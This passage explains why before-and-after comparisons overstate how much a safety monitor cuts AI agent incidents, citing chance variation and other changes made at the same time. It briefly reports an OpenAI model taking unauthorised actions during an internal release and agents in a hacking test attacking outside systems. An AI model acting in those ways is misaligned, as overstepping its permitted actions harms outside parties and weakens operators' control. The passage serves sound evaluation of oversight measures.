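The simplest comparison is between the months before and after a company installs a monitor. This is valid only if the earlier trend would have continued without the monitor and nothing else changed. Companies rarely meet either condition, because they often add safeguards after something has gone wrong. Suppose an agent causes four incidents a month on average, and the number varies by chance. If the company installs a monitor after a month with nine incidents, it should expect four the next month even if the monitor does nothing, which would look like a 56% fall. Records from more of the earlier months would show that nine was unusual.

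OpenAI's experience with a long-running model shows how hard it is to meet the second condition. IT Brief UK reports that the model took unauthorised actions during a limited internal release, and that the company halted access and made several changes before restoring it. According to OpenAI, these included training the model to remember instructions during long runs, adding a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user, and improving the tools for inspecting the agent's work. If unauthorised actions became rarer afterwards, it would be unclear how much of the drop, if any, was due to the monitor.

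Other safeguards can have effects large enough to hide a monitor's contribution. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI repeated the hacking test with the instructions and surrounding software that its public products use. The agents' tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold without a monitor. A company that changed its agents' instructions and installed a monitor in the same week could easily credit the monitor with such a drop. If it made the two changes a few months apart, its records would at least show when the drop began.
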